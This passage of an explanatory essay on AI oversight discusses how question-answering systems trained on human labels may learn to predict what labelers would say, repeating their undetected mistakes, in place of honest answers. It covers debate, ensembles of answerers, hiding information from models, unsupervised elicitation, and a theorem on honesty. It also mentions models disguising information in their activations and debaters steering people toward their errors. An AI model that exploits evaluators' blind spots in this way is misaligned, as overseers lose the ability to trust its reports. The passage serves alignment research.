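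Christiano replied that a complex process may take a lot of computation to predict. If the labelers have help from AI systems as large as the question answerer, the question answerer can't simply simulate those systems, because it would have to contain something its own size. It would need an indirect method, such as working out how a game between several such systems would end. He thought this would make the complex process harder to specify than the simple one, though perhaps not by a huge number of bits. He worried most that an efficient predictor of the simple process might need the same kind of indirect method, which would remove the difference.

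Later work suggests that the remaining mistakes will be the worst ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that do safety research under human review. Training agents to win reviewers' approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Selecting and training better judges, designing clearer interfaces and organizing structured discussion among experts would all help, but Bowkis and colleagues think these steps would probably not be enough. Dividing a hard judgment into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier, and the researchers say it is an open question how far that holds for this kind of research.

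They also stress that reviewers share biases. A majority vote helps when labelers miss a chair independently. If they all miss it for the same reason, the vote is wrong as often as any one of them, and because it is unanimous, the wrong answer looks well supported.

Another response is to accept that some mistakes will remain and limit the harm they do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* applies this to debate, in which one AI system, Alice, argues that a claim is true, another, Bob, argues that it is false, and people settle small points along the way. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, without assuming which ones. Bob may rewrite people's answers to any set of questions up to that share. If both sides play perfectly, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives any such rewriting,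 so she can't win by exploiting people's mistakes.

However, she may also lose when she is right. A reader pointed out that Bob might reject every answer relevant to the claim, since the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. The proposal also depends on how engineers measure the share, ε. People may err on 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could steer them towards that 1 percent. When the reader asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers, the reply was that spending more time and expertise on some questions gives a partial check. Otherwise, engineers might raise ε until the debates stop being useful and then lower it a little, but that wouldn't measure how often people are wrong.

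### Several labelers and several answerers

Christiano and colleagues also describe what they would do if they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare. They would train many question answerers on different data, using labelers likely to make different mistakes and a small amount of extremely careful labeling. Some would learn from cautious labels, others from questions chosen to be hard for a labeler-predictor. They would hold some data back from the predictor so that it couldn't reliably predict what the evaluators could notice. If any answerer reported tampering with the camera, they would treat the plan as dangerous.

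They would trust a lone report of tampering because an answerer that does well in training and fails elsewhere is probably predicting what people would say, and people who watch a convincing fake see nothing wrong. A report that a person wouldn't have made is therefore more likely to come from an honest answerer. This reasoning fails if training rewards answerers for reporting tampering or simply for disagreeing with one another.

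Suppose each of ten answerers has a 20 percent chance of being honest. If those chances are independent, at least one is honest 89 percent of the time. If a shared flaw in the labels or the training method makes all ten honest or dishonest together, the chance that at least one is honest is still 20 percent. Variety therefore helps with mistakes that only some labelers make, but does little about those they all make. Christiano and colleagues thought this mixture of methods might work in practice for the vault, but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to run their own internal searches for good answers.

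### Hiding information about people

If only predictable mistakes matter, engineers could also make the mistakes harder to predict without changing the labels. For example, they could omit the labeler's name so the model can't learn which people miss hidden chairs. Christiano considered a more ambitious version in 2021, in which the AI learns as little as possible about people or its own training.

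He doubted it would work. An AI that saw nothing about people couldn't reuse a model of them to answer questions, but in practice some information about people would leak. Tools, buildings and writing show how the people who made them think. The labels also contain such information, because a model that has learned from thousands of answers about what people infer from video has enough to imitate those inferences, even if it has never seen a person.

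Enforcing the secrecy is also hard. One design trains the model against an adversary that tries to extract facts about people from the model's activations. If the adversary already knows those facts, its success doesn't show that the activations contain them, and engineers can't check by rerunning training in many worlds with different kinds of people. If they keep the adversary too weak to learn the facts on its own, the model may be able to disguise them in its activations.

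Christiano worried more broadly about relying on a fixed set of secrets while the model gets better at working them out. He preferred to make the labeling process complex by adding AI systems to it, because that complexity can grow as the model does. He compared the difference to that between a cipher with a secret key and one with an unpublished design. He granted that hiding information would defeat some of his arguments for why copying is easy to learn, and was willing to return to that approach if everything else failed. However, engineers who start from a language model trained on human writing can hide very little from it.

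### Doing without human labels

Some researchers avoid the labelers' mistakes by not using labels on the hard questions. Easy-to-hard generalization is essentially Christiano's naive training strategy, which trains only on questions with reliable answers. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels and looks for answers that are consistent with one another according to a model already trained on a large body of text.

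*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that several methods of this kind have matched fine-tuning on correct labels, and it attributes their success to a preference for simplicity. A pretrained model can be treated as a code that gives likely text short descriptions and unlikely text long ones. The most coherent set of answers, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as a whole, then has the shortest description. Whether those answers are true depends on what the model had already learned.

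A 2022 method called contrast-consistent search shows the difficulty. It trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements, such as "There are four chairs" followed by "yes" and by "no". If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions, it minimizes

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes a lack of confidence. A probe that tracks the truth might give 0.99 and 0.01, for a loss of 0.0001. A probe that tracks the labeler's beliefs would give 0.01 and 0.99, and its loss would be the same. A probe that tracks any other feature that cleanly separates the two versions would also have the same loss.

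Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested unsupervised elicitation methods on two Llama 3.1 models from 2024. No method they tried was reliable. When asked which political statements from a fact-checking site were accurate, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On math problems, accuracy fell when a character in the prompt agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. They list human beliefs among the features that may stand out to a model more than truth does. A method that found human beliefs instead of truth would reproduce the labelers' mistakes without using any labels.

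They also tested whether the methods could pick out malicious computer commands after seeing training sets that were 50, 99 or 100 percent safe. The methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because they picked up on things like the length of the answer, and they often got worse as malicious examples became rarer. The vault's owner would face the same problem, since most of her clips show no theft. Another test mixed math problems with political opinions, which have no settled answer, and the methods were often at least as confident about the opinions. One method marked every liberal opinion as correct.

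Canavan and colleagues then tried combining unsupervised methods with easy labeled questions, and averaging several probes. Both sometimes helped. Averaging, for example, avoided the political sorting but failed on a similar test with online comments. They didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and they admit that some of their datasets are unrealistic. In a summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they warn that these methods are most useful where nobody has correct answers, so nobody would notice if one failed.

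### What correct feedback can achieve

Friedl and colleagues work out what would happen if engineers removed every mistake from the training labels. They represent a question answerer and its surroundings as a causal influence diagram, a network whose arrows show which variables affect which others, with special nodes for the system's decisions and its reward. In their example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports don't record sunshine, so its developers can't check answers about sunshine directly.

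They count an answer as truthful if it is correct and honest if it is the most probable one given the system's own beliefs. If an evaluator always rewards correct answers and only those, then

expected reward for answer a = probability that a is true, given what the system believes and observes

The system therefore does best by giving the answer it thinks most probable, which is the honest one. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a football referee who earns a reward for each call that an infallible video review confirms. He should report his best guess every time, even though he will sometimes be wrong. They also prove that if the system's observations determine the answer, and it is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones.

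When labelers' mistakes are learnable, a system that earns the most reward repeats them even when it believes something else. Friedl and colleagues conclude that every "robustly capable" system, meaning one that does as well as possible under every change in conditions, must then be an "evaluation simulator", their term for a labeler-predictor. Their proof shows this only for the questions the labelers get wrong. If the system has to be capable only under the training conditions, one that answers honestly with narrow exceptions would do equally well. The theorem also doesn't cover trained networks, because they fall short of the best possible performance.

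The impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method doesn't favor any one of the systems that perform best in training. Under those conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator. For example, an engineer might correctly label every piece of code in the training set as working or faulty. A system that reports whether the code works and a system that reports what the engineer would say then earn the same reward on every training example. The two would give different answers about code with a flaw too subtle for her to find, but her feedback doesn't favor either one.

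The theorem therefore shows that feedback on answers alone can't guarantee honesty. It doesn't show how likely training is to produce the simulator rather than an honest system. It also doesn't apply to training methods that prefer some equally good systems over others, such as those that penalize size or running time. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might also give feedback based on a system's internal workings. Their proofs assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they leave out the problem of translating between different descriptions of it. This makes the result stronger in one respect, since it shows that perfect labels can fail to guarantee honesty even when translation is trivial.
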